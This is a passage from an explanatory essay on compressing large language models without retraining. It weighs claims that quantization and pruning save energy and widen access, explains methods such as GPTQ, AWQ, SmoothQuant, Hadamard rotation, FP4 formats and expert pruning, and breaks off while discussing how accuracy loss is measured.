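# Compressing Large Language Models Without Retraining: Does It Save Energy and Widen Access?

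## The argument for compression and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developers set by training it on a large body of text. Training-free post-training compression makes a finished model smaller without training it again. An engineer stores the weights in fewer bits or removes some of them, and needs to run at most a small sample of text through the model to decide how.

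Papers that propose such methods tend to argue that compression saves energy and lets more people use the technology, because large models are expensive and use a lot of electricity, while smaller ones are cheaper to run and fit on cheaper machines. *FPTQuant* (2025), which describes a method for storing models in fewer bits, says briefly in its impact statement that smaller bit widths reduce the energy use and environmental impact of language models, and that the lower cost could bring them within reach of economically disadvantaged people. *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression* (2025) claims broader benefits, including lower energy per token, a smaller carbon footprint for AI services, digital inclusion, and wider participation in research by universities, small companies and regions with little computing infrastructure.

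Other papers make only part of the claim. In its statement of benefits, *HADVQ* (2026) mentions memory, deployment costs and access, but not energy. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that storing weights in fewer bits reduces energy use and emissions, but studies something else. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) offer a rare caution in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, a study of removing parts of models: "memory reduction is not automatically an inference-energy saving". They measured memory and speed in selected configurations and declined to infer energy use from those measurements.

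The argument for compression has several steps, and papers often use evidence for one of them, usually that the model now takes up less memory, to support the others. A paragraph at the end of an engineering paper can't be expected to defend a social claim in full. Mesquita and Oliveira's *A Systematic Review on Language Model Compression* examined thirty peer-reviewed studies and found that practical work on the long-term sustainability and social effects of compression is rare. Its introduction gives the full argument and traces the worry about cost and energy to two papers from 2019.

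### Where the argument came from

The earlier of the two is *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), in which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the carbon dioxide emissions from training the language models of the day. They ran each model for up to a day, sampled the processors' power draw, and multiplied it by the full training time that the model's developers had published. They then added 58 per cent for cooling and other data-centre overheads and converted the electricity into carbon dioxide at the average rate for the United States. Training one ordinary translation model emitted an estimated 192 pounds of carbon dioxide. An automated search through many possible designs for such a model emitted an estimated 626,155 pounds, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including its fuel. The five-car comparison became famous, but it is often quoted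 without this context. *Compression Method Matters* (2026), for example, applies it to the training of a single large model, which is off by a factor of more than three thousand if that model is the translation model.

Strubell and colleagues also worried about access. By 2019 the best results required hardware that few universities could afford, whereas a decade earlier most researchers could train their models on an ordinary laptop or server. To address unequal access, they proposed a government-funded computing cloud for academics. They called for more efficient algorithms and hardware in a separate recommendation.

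Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, tied the two aims together. They asked the field to judge research by its efficiency as well as its accuracy, in order to make AI "greener and more inclusive", so that an undergraduate with a laptop could write papers good enough for the leading conferences. They broke the cost of a research result into three factors:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

Here E is the computation needed to process one example, D the number of examples in the training data, and H the number of experiments needed to settle the model's design. Compressing a finished model can lower only E. Schwartz and colleagues observed that most existing work on efficient models did not reduce D or H, though they acknowledged that running a model efficiently could matter more once it was in production. *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review with the same main title as their paper, found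 that the literature still uses their definition as the main reference for the term.

The rationale began as an argument about the resources used in research, mostly for training. Compression papers apply it to inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. There is a decent reason for this, since the spread of chatbots and coding assistants has shifted much of the computing and energy burden from training to inference (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026, *Understanding Efficiency*). *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026) also cites projections that inference will dominate the carbon footprint of language models. But the move changes the problem, because the electricity used for inference depends on how many requests people send, and that number can change when requests get cheaper. A training run ends, and someone can estimate its electricity use from a log.

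### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are fragments of a few letters each. According to *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a technical essay, a typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 250,000 tokens. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software uses those probabilities to pick one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A 400-token answer therefore takes about 400 runs.

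The weights stay fixed during inference. Their size in memory is the number of weights times the bits used for each, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Training changes the weights and, according to an article in ACM Queue, can process all the tokens of a text in parallel because the whole text already exists, which keeps the chips busy. When a model writes, it has to generate each token before it can start on the next.

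Inference has two phases for this reason. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. To avoid reprocessing all the earlier text at every step, the software keeps intermediate results for each token in a store called the KV cache. *What is your GPU*, a plain-language guide from the Belgian research institute imec, describes how prefill builds up this cache and how each decode step reads from it and feeds in only the newest token. The cache grows in proportion to the combined length of the prompt and answer. In a long conversation it can take up a lot of memory, and compressing the weights does not shrink the cache.

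The two phases strain different parts of the chip. Work is compute-bound when the speed of arithmetic limits it, and memory-bound when the limit is the speed at which data travel from memory to the arithmetic units. A little algebra shows where the boundary lies. Suppose a model has P weights of b bytes each, the hardware can move W bytes and perform F operations per second, and it processes B tokens together. Moving the weights takes Pb/W seconds. The arithmetic takes about 2PB/F seconds, since each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight. The two times are equal when

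B = Fb / 2W

and P has dropped out, so in this approximation the size of the model is irrelevant. *How fast can an LLM go?*, another technical essay, works the sum for hardware with F = 3.96 × 10¹⁵ and W = 6.70 × 10¹², at one byte per weight, and gets 295 tokens. Below that number the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. With a single token the imbalance is extreme: for 8 billion one-byte weights, the same hardware needs about 1.2 milliseconds to move the weights and about 4 microseconds to do the sums.

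A prompt of several hundred tokens exceeds the threshold by itself, so prefill is often compute-bound, though Delavande and colleagues note that it is memory-bound when prompts are very short. Decode processes only one token per request per step, so it starts far below the threshold. The usual remedy is to process many requests together. The number of requests a chip processes at once is the batch size, and a larger batch uses each reading of the weights for more requests. Batch size is limited because each request needs its own KV cache and users will not wait long for a batch to fill. Better chips are not closing the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips (at 64-bit precision) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory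 bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters determine how much memory it occupies, while its active parameters, those used for a given token, determine how much arithmetic that token requires. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on compressing these models, gives two examples from the Qwen family, one with 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active, and one with 122 billion total and 10 billion active. At 16 bits, the larger model needs 244 gigabytes for its weights, although each token uses only about a twelfth of them. Deleting experts reduces the total parameters. But if the router still selects the same number of experts for each token, the arithmetic per token doesn't change, so a model can become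 much smaller without becoming proportionately cheaper to run.

### Energy, power and what to divide by

Power is the rate of energy use. One watt is one joule per second, and one watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A chip that draws 500 watts for 10 seconds uses 5,000 joules, about 1.4 Wh. Because energy is power multiplied by time, a faster model does not necessarily use less energy. If a change halves the running time but doubles the power, the energy used stays the same.

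Inference energy is measured per token or per response. Energy per response is the energy per token multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer. At half a joule per token (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic), a 400-token answer takes 200 joules, or 0.056 Wh. If compression cut the energy per token by a fifth but the compressed model needed 500 tokens to give the same answer, the energy per response would not change. Batch size can also change the figure a good deal, because the chip's electricity is divided among all the requests in the batch. So can the boundary of the measurement, which may include only the chip, the whole server, or the building with its cooling, as in the 58 per cent that Strubell and colleagues added.

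### The four premises

With these terms, the argument for compression comes apart into four claims:

1. The compressed model still does the job.
2. It uses less energy per answer.
3. Total use does not rise enough to cancel the saving.
4. Smaller size and lower cost let more people use capable models.

The environmental conclusion, that compression lowers the energy spent on running models, requires premises 1, 2 and 3. Quality matters because compression saves energy only if people accept the compressed model's answers in place of the original's. Someone who has to ask three times, or who gives up and goes back to the larger model, has saved no energy. The premise about energy per answer is the one people most often infer from smaller files, but smaller files alone cannot establish it. Fewer bits mean fewer bytes to move, which should help when work is memory-bound. But as Basta explains,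 the software may have to convert the weights back to a larger format before it can calculate with them, and that extra work can use up the theoretical saving.

The access conclusion requires only premises 1 and 4. A compressed model could use as much energy per answer as the original, or more, and still widen access, because it fits on a machine that somebody already owns. A rise in total use does not weaken the case for access, since it is roughly what advocates hope for. Quality also matters here, though in a slightly different way. Premise 4 is about capable models, so a compressed model that has lost the ability people wanted it for does not count. Compression also adds little if a small uncompressed model of the same size does the job equally well.

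The two conclusions are usually presented as a pair, and they do not sit together as easily as that suggests. Suppose people obtain N answers from a model at an energy of e₀ each, and compression lowers this to e₁ but also brings ΔN additional answers. The net saving is

N(e₀ − e₁) − ΔN·e₁

which is positive only while ΔN/N is smaller than e₀/e₁ − 1. If compression halves the energy per answer, use can grow by anything short of 100 per cent before the saving is gone. If it lowers the energy by 30 per cent, the limit is about 43 per cent. Now take a person who had no capable model before and runs a compressed one on a laptop. That person is a success for premise 4. In the energy account the same person belongs entirely to ΔN, because there was no earlier consumption to reduce.

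If compression does widen access, premise 3 is therefore harder to defend. *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression* lists possible harms as well as benefits. The harms include large-scale disinformation and wider surveillance, both of which involve a great deal of additional use, but the list omits the electricity that this use would take. When increased use eats into an expected saving, economists call the loss the rebound effect. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for its direct form: a gain in efficiency, and demand that responds to it. Premise 4 already assumes that demand responds to some degree.

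This is a tension rather than a contradiction, because Premise 4 is about how many people can use a model, while energy use depends on the number and length of the answers it generates. A million new users who each ask a few short questions a week may add less to the total than one company that responds to lower prices by running its software agents all night.

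## How a trained model is compressed without further training

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, and pruning removes weights, layers or experts. Either can be done with or without retraining the model, but retraining takes far more computation. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes quantization methods that round the weights during extensive retraining from post-training methods, which start with a finished model and typically need a few thousand data samples and a few hours of computation.

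Training here means gradient training, in which a program repeatedly runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error (backpropagation), and adjusts all the weights slightly. A compression method is training-free if it does not use this process. It may still run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to measure the values computed inside it. It may also change the weights, as long as it calculates the changes directly, for example by solving a least-squares problem for one layer at a time.

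Three well-known approaches fall outside this definition because each requires a training run. Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" (Wallace, Ombuki-Berman and Ezzati-Jivan, 2025, *Optimization Strategies for Enhancing Resource Efficiency in Transformers & Large Language Models*). Quantization-aware training uses backpropagation to update the weights while rounding them, so that the model adapts to the rounding. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes its training cost as too high for large language models. Pruning followed by fine-tuning cuts parts out of a model and then trains the rest to make up for the loss. NVIDIA's Minitron method combines pruning with distillation, using the uncut model as the teacher, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies it to a Polish-language model. These approaches may well produce better small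 models, but somebody with one graphics card and a downloaded model usually can't afford the training.

### Rounding to the nearest level

The simplest quantization method is round-to-nearest. It lays a grid of evenly spaced levels over the range of the weights and replaces each weight with the number of its nearest level. Basta defines the grid by two quantities, the scale S and the zero-point Z:

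S = (v_max − v_min) / (q_max − q_min)

Z = q_min − v_min / S

Here v_min and v_max are the smallest and largest weights, and q_min and q_max are the smallest and largest integers the format can store, which at 4 bits are −8 and 7. The scale S is the distance between neighbouring levels. The zero-point Z, rounded to a whole number, is the integer that represents zero. The software stores a weight x as q = round(x/S) + Z and recovers it approximately as S(q − Z).

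Weights tend to lie about evenly on both sides of zero, so most software uses a symmetric version with Z = 0 and, for N bits,

S = max|x| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

At 4 bits, the divisor is 7 and the integers run from −7 to 7, which leaves one of the sixteen codes unused. All ten quantization configurations in Basta's tests use the symmetric version by default. A zero-point is more useful for lopsided data. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) point out in *LLM.int8()* that non-negative numbers leave half of a symmetric grid unused.

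In a set of six weights (0.70, −0.42, 0.18, −0.07, 0.33 and −0.56), the largest magnitude is 0.70, so the 4-bit scale is 0.70/7 = 0.1. Adding a seventh weight of 7.00, ten times the previous largest, raises the scale for the whole set to 7.00/7 = 1.0.

| Original weight | Stored, S = 0.1 | Recovered | Error | Stored, S = 1.0 | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
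| −0.42 | −4 | −0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| −0.07 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| −0.56 | −6 | −0.60 | 0.04 | −1 | −1.00 | 0.44 |
| 7.00 | (absent) | | | 7 | 7.00 | 0.00 |

Adding the outlier raises the average error of the other six weights from 0.023 to 0.29 and turns four of them into zero. A zero-point would help only somewhat, because the range from −0.56 to 7.00 still gives a step of 0.50. The software could also keep the small scale and clip the outlier to 0.70, but then the largest weight would be a tenth of its true value. Most of the methods below address this problem.

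### Giving each group its own scale

An outlier harms only the weights that share its scale. If the seventh weight had used a different scale, the first six would have kept their step of 0.1. A program can use one scale for a whole matrix, one for each row or column, or one for each small group of weights. According to Basta, these groups typically contain 32 to 128 weights.

The extra scales take up memory. A 16-bit scale shared by g weights adds 16/g bits per weight, so "4-bit" weights take 4.125 bits each in groups of 128 and 4.5 bits each in groups of 32. A model with 8 billion weights then takes 4.125 or 4.5 gigabytes instead of 4. With groups of only four weights, the scales would take as much memory as the weights themselves.

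Bitsandbytes, a widely used software library, reduces this overhead by quantizing the scales too. Its 4-bit format, NF4, normally has one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights, an overhead of 0.5 bits per weight. Storing the scales in 8 bits cuts that to about 0.13. NF4's sixteen levels follow the quantiles of a bell curve instead of an even grid, so they lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. HQQ, another method in Basta's comparison, keeps the even grid but searches for the scale and zero-point that best reproduce the weights, using an error measure that gives outliers less influence. Both methods work from the weights alone, so neither needs calibration data.

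### Outliers in the activations

Rounding the weights saves memory, but the chip may still do its arithmetic in 16 bits. Delavande and colleagues describe how, in the 4-bit case, the software packs two weights into each byte and unpacks them just before multiplying. To use a chip's faster 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, the software must also round the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. In engineers' shorthand, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both.

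Activations are harder to round than weights. Dettmers and colleagues found that in models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, a few activations in every layer are far larger than the rest. A single text sequence in a model of that size produced about 150,000 of these outliers, but they occurred in only six channels, which are fixed positions in the list of activations that represents each token. The outliers cannot be clipped, because the model's predictions depend on them. When the researchers set the outlier channels to zero, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 600 to 1,000 per cent. Setting the same number of randomly chosen channels to zero raised it by about 0.1 per cent.

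*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many quantization levels outliers leave for the other channels. An 8-bit format has 256 levels. If the largest activation in the matrix is m, a channel whose largest value is mᵢ can use only about 256 × mᵢ/m of them. Outliers are about 100 times larger than typical activations, so an ordinary channel gets two or three levels.

A separate scale for every channel would solve this in theory, but hardware can't apply those scales efficiently. Each output of a layer is a sum over channels, X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + X₃W₃ and so on. If all the activations in that sum share a scale, the chip can add the integer products and multiply by the scale once at the end. With separate scales, it has to rescale every product before adding, which loses the speed advantage of integer arithmetic.

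At run time, LLM.int8() picks out the channels that contain an activation larger than 6.0 in magnitude, multiplies those in 16 bits and all the others in 8 bits, and adds the results. In models of up to 13 billion parameters there were never more than seven such channels, so more than 99.9 per cent of the values stayed in 8 bits. On the 13-billion-parameter model, plain 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than that of a model half the size, and LLM.int8() brought it back to 12.45. Xiao and colleagues object that this mixture of precisions is hard to run efficiently on real chips.

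SmoothQuant, their alternative, changes the numbers before rounding them. It divides each activation channel by a factor s and multiplies the corresponding weights by the same factor. The product does not change, since (X/s)(sW) = XW, but the activations now have a narrower range and the weights a somewhat wider one. For channel j the factor is

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

where α controls how much of the difficulty moves to the weights. Suppose a channel's largest activation is 64 and its largest weight is 0.25. With α = 0.5, the factor is 8/0.5 = 16, and both maxima become 4. Xiao and colleagues estimated the activation ranges from 512 random sentences and found that α = 0.5 suited most models, though one with more severe outliers needed 0.75. The software can usually build the division into the preceding layer in advance, so it adds no work at run time.

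### Protecting the weights that matter

AWQ applies a similar rescaling to a different problem. It leaves the activations in 16 bits and aims to make 3-bit or 4-bit weights more accurate. Lin and colleagues first rounded all the weights of OPT-6.7B, an open-weight model from Meta, to 3 bits, which raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1 per cent of the weight channels in 16 bits, choosing them in three ways. Random channels did not help (24.23), and the channels with the largest weights helped very little (22.37). Choosing the channels that receive the largest activations brought perplexity down to 11.39. The size of a weight alone is a poor guide to its importance because an error in the weight affects the output in proportion to the activation it multiplies.

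Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights is awkward for hardware, so AWQ multiplies the important channels by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching activations by s. If the group's scale stays the same, the rounding error in those channels shrinks by a factor of s. In the worked example, doubling 0.33 gives 0.66, which rounds to 0.7. Halving that gives 0.35, an error of 0.02, compared with 0.03 when 0.33 is rounded directly. The worst possible error for that weight halves, from 0.05 to 0.025.

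If the factor s is too large, an enlarged weight becomes the largest in its group and increases the scale for the other weights. Lin and colleagues got their best result at s = 2. At s = 4, the scale changed in 21.2 per cent of groups and perplexity rose again. AWQ therefore sets each channel's factor to the channel's average activation raised to a power between 0 and 1. It tries a range of powers and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least.

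### Correcting one rounding error with another

GPTQ uses the calibration data more heavily. Instead of minimising the error in each weight, it minimises the error in the layer's output:

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the original weight matrix, Ŵ the quantized one, and X the layer's inputs on the calibration text. The two aims differ because errors in different weights can cancel out. Take the weights 0.33 and −0.56 from the example, and suppose that their inputs are nearly always equal, so that only the sum of the weights matters. That sum is −0.23. Rounding each weight separately gives 0.30 and −0.60, a sum of −0.30. GPTQ would round the first weight to 0.30, notice the shortfall of 0.03 in the arithmetic, and add it to the second weight, which becomes −0.53 and rounds to −0.50. The sum is now −0.20, and the error has fallen from 0.07 to 0.03, although the second weight is further from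 its original value than before.

For real layers, the size of each correction depends on how the inputs vary together. After rounding weight q, the algorithm changes all the weights it has not yet rounded by

δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (H⁻¹)_:,q

where quant(w_q) is the rounded weight and H = 2XXᵀ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output error. This is what papers mean when they say that GPTQ uses second-order information.

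The correction rule comes from an earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, which took about an hour on an image model with 25 million parameters and would have been far too slow for a language model. That method chose the best weight to round next in each row of the matrix separately. Frantar and colleagues found that the order makes little difference in large layers. GPTQ therefore uses the same order for every row, so it can update the inverse Hessian once per column rather than once per weight. It also processes the columns in batches of 128, to reduce the time the chip spends moving data, and rearranges the calculation to stop numerical errors from building up. With these changes, GPTQ could quantize a model with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one graphics chip.

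Researchers disagree about how much a method should rely on its calibration text. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can overfit this text, which distorts the model on other kinds of text. AWQ measures only the average size of each activation channel, so it is less likely to overfit. But it ignores how errors in different weights combine, which GPTQ takes into account.

### Spreading outliers by rotation

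Rotation methods remove outliers by mixing the channels together. Multiplying the activations X and the weights W by the same rotation matrix R leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the two rotations cancel: (XR)(WR)ᵀ = XWᵀ. The usual choice for R is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude and differ only in sign, so each new channel is an equal mixture of all the old ones. A four-channel Hadamard rotation turns the activations (8, 1, −1, 0) into (4, 3, 5, 4). The sum of the squares stays at 66, but the largest value drops from 8 to 5, and the new values are close enough in size to share a scale.

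The earlier methods QuIP and QuIP# rotated only the weights. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) extended rotation to the activations and the KV cache, making it possible to store all three in 4 bits and do every matrix multiplication in 4-bit arithmetic. It merges most of the rotations into the weights in advance, and the rest add one and a half Hadamard operations per layer while the model runs. QuaRot combines rotation with the other methods, by default using GPTQ to round the rotated weights and round-to-nearest for the activations.

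According to *DFRot* (2024), two later methods in this family, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, train the rotation matrices instead of choosing them at random. Papers usually group them with post-training quantization because they start from a finished model. On a strict reading, however, they are not training-free, even though they train only the rotations.

The KV cache holds two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer. Unlike the weights, it doesn't exist until someone uses the model, so to compress it the software has to round each new entry as the model writes. Ashkboos and colleagues describe how cache quantization went from 4 bits to 3 bits with a method called KVQuant and to 2 bits with one called KIVI. To generate a token, the model compares a new vector, the query, with all the stored keys. The keys contain outliers of their own, so QuaRot rotates the query and the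 keys in the same way. The rotation makes the keys easier to round and doesn't change the results of the comparison. With QuaRot, the decode phase of a 70-billion-parameter model needed up to 3.89 times less memory.

### Four-bit floating-point formats

Newer chips can do arithmetic directly on 4-bit floating-point numbers, known as FP4. Each has one bit for the sign, two for an exponent and one for a fraction, which allows the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Like NF4 values, these are closer together near zero. Because their range is small, FP4 numbers are grouped into blocks that share a scale factor.

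The two main formats differ in their blocks and scales. MXFP4, an industry standard, has blocks of 32 numbers, and its scale must be a power of two. NVFP4, from NVIDIA, has blocks of 16 and a more precise 8-bit scale, plus one scale for the whole matrix. *ScaleSweep* (2026) describes the usual way of setting the NVFP4 scales: the largest number in the matrix determines the overall scale, and the largest in each block determines the block's scale. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, give the average storage as 4.25 bits per number for MXFP4 and 4.5 for NVFP4. The same arithmetic puts them beside the older formats:

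| Format | Spacing of levels | Numbers per scale | Bits per scale | Average bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit integer | even | 128 | 16 | 4.125 |
| 4-bit integer | even | 32 | 16 | 4.5 |
| NF4 | bell-curve quantiles | 64 | 32 | 4.5 |
| MXFP4 | floating-point | 32 | 8 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | floating-point | 16 | 8 | 4.5 |
| MXFP6 | floating-point | 32 | 8 | 6.25 |

Floating-point levels are not always more accurate than integer levels. For the six weights in the example, the standard MXFP4 rule gives a scale of 0.125 and an average error of 0.036. NVFP4 can use a scale of 0.70/6, with an average error of 0.029. The integer grid has the lowest average error, 0.023, because these six weights are spread fairly evenly, unlike real weights, which cluster near zero. In tests on real models, Egiazarian and colleagues similarly found that FP4 "is not an automatic upgrade" over 4-bit integers.

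In MXFP4, the power-of-two scale can cause the largest number in a block to be clipped. After scaling, that number can fall anywhere from 4 up to 8, but the highest level is 6. For example, a block with a maximum of 0.95 gets a scale of 0.125, so its largest number scales to 7.6, which the software clips to 6 and recovers as 0.75. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) proposes doubling the scale whenever the scaled maximum is 7 or more. The software then recovers 0.95 as 1.00. This rule needs no calibration data, and it improved on the standard rule in 67 per cent of the configurations tested with 4-bit weights and activations.

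Egiazarian and colleagues show, both mathematically and in experiments, that with round-to-nearest, rotation improves MXFP4 but harms NVFP4. NVFP4 already reproduces the largest number in each block quite accurately, and rotation spreads error onto it. NVFP4's small blocks are another reason. Unrotated weights have many values near zero and a few large ones. In small blocks, this distribution produces less average error than the bell curve that rotation creates, but in large blocks it produces more. Frumkin and colleagues found the same pattern on average across six models, though the best recipe for an individual model did not always follow it.

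### Removing weights, layers and experts

Pruning has an obvious starting point, which is to remove the smallest weights. Magnitude pruning does this, and it worked well on earlier neural networks but fails badly on large language models. The reason is the one Lin and colleagues found for quantization: a small weight can matter a great deal if its input is large. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply the two. In their method, Wanda, the score of the weight that connects input j to output i is

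S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂

where ‖X_j‖₂, the norm of input j, is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the calibration text. Suppose the weights 0.70 and −0.07 have inputs with norms of 1 and 50. Their scores are 0.70 and 3.5, so Wanda would remove the larger weight and keep the smaller one. It compares only weights that feed the same output, so each output loses the same share. Sun and colleagues calculated the scores from 128 text sequences and left the surviving weights unchanged.

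*SparseGPT* (2023), which appeared a few months earlier, removes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, much as GPTQ does after rounding. Both methods descend from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning technique from the early 1990s. SparseGPT could remove 50 to 60 per cent of the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters in under four and a half hours. Sun and colleagues show that Wanda uses a simplified version of SparseGPT's score that ignores how inputs vary together. Wanda's score can be 300 times faster to compute, and the pruned models perform about equally well.

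Setting half the weights to zero shrinks the file by less than half, because the software must also record where the remaining weights belong. This can be done with one bit per position. A 16-bit model with half its weights removed therefore needs an average of 9 bits per original weight, or 56 per cent of its former size. A 4-bit model needs 3 bits, or 75 per cent, so pruning saves proportionately less in a quantized model. Scattered zeros also provide little speedup on most chips. NVIDIA's hardware can skip them if they follow a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four consecutive weights are non-zero. Wanda and SparseGPT can both produce this pattern, though accuracy falls somewhat further.

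Removing whole layers avoids this bookkeeping. A language model is a stack of similar layers, each of which adds a change to the list of numbers that represents each token. If a layer's output is nearly the same as its input, deleting it may do little harm to the model's predictions. *ShortGPT* (2024) scores each layer by comparing its input with its output on calibration text, and deletes the layers that change the least. Other methods delete a layer and measure how much worse the predictions become. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports that, when twelve layers are to be deleted from Llama-2-7B, ShortGPT's score selects layers 19 to 30 of the model's 32 layers, which are numbered 0 to 31. The selection stops just before the last layer, which fits the finding of *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) that many deep layers are dispensable but the last one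 is essential. Deleting a layer reduces memory, arithmetic and the size of the KV cache, while quantizing the weights or setting scattered weights to zero cannot reduce all three.

Low-rank factorisation replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. If it is close to the product of a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix and a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix, storing those two instead halves the size. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the best such pair without training. The saving depends on how narrow the two matrices can be, since at a width of 2,048 they contain as many weights as the original.

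In mixture-of-experts models, the experts are the natural parts to remove because they make up most of the weights. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) scores each expert by the weight the router gives it (the gate value) and the size of its output, averaged over only the tokens for which the router selects it. An expert with an important function therefore does not get a low score just because it is rarely used. The method removes the experts with the lowest scores, and the router chooses among the rest. With half their experts removed, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, two very large Chinese open-weight models, lost no more than 2 per cent of their accuracy on code generation.

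Lasby and colleagues argue that merging similar experts has a built-in flaw, although earlier work had suggested it was better than deleting any. A merged expert can only blend the two originals in a fixed proportion. If the router gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.1 for one token and 0.1 and 0.3 for another, the merged expert is wrong for at least one of the tokens unless the originals were identical. The expected error grows with how much the router varies the mixture and how different the experts are. Deletion causes an error only when the router would have chosen the missing expert. Their derivation simplifies the experts to linear functions, and they concede that neither approach is better in every case. They also note that merging had done better on multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to write anything. Deletion did better when they tested the models on generating code,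 mathematics and prose.

### Methods in use in 2026, and models that arrive in 4 bits

Most of these algorithms date from 2022 to 2024, and engineers still use them, though more as parts to combine than as alternatives to choose between. Basta's 2026 comparison covered seven libraries, including implementations of GPTQ and AWQ, bitsandbytes with both NF4 and the LLM.int8() split, and TorchAO, which can combine 4-bit weights with 2:4 sparsity. Frumkin and colleagues, writing in November 2026, treat the number format, the rotation, the rounding algorithm and the choice of scale as separate settings. They tested GPTQ alongside a newer method, Qronos, which also corrects for errors carried over from earlier layers, and concluded that the best combination depends on the format. They also found that using 6-bit activations with 4-bit weights recovers most of the accuracy lost when both are in 4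 bits. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support both FP4 formats, and AMD's recent Instinct accelerators support MXFP4.

Some developers have begun to compress their own models during training. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with the expert weights in MXFP4, after training them further in that format. Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training with 4-bit integers for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. The practice may spread, because it is becoming feasible to train models in 4 bits from the start. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained models with 4-bit arithmetic, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) includes a recipe for 4-bit training that borrows the Hadamard rotation from post-training quantization.

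Training-free methods can do less for a model released this way, because its developer has already reduced it from 16 bits to 4 and used training to limit the damage. Anyone who wants it smaller must go down to 3 or 2 bits, where rounding errors are much larger, or remove experts or layers. Training-free methods can still compress the KV cache, as well as the many models that developers release in 16 or 8 bits.

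## What a compressed model loses

Every compression method changes the model's predictions a little. Premise 1 is that the compressed model still works well enough for its task, and whether that is true depends a good deal on how researchers measure what the model loses.

### Measuring the loss

The cheapest measure is perplexity. A program runs an existing text through the model and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

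perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

A perplexity of 10 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Measuring perplexity requires no test questions or grading, but Šubić (2025) warns in *Quantization Methods for Energy Efficient LLM Deployments* that two models with similar perplexity can perform very differently on practical tasks.

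Most evaluations therefore use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and report recovery, the compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's. Answers can change even when recovery is 100 per cent. Suppose both models answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the compressed one gets 50 of the original's correct answers wrong and 50 of its wrong answers right. The score is the same, but at least a tenth of the answers have changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips and found them across several compression techniques. Their compressed models also did significantly worse than the originals on MT-Bench, a test of free-form conversation.

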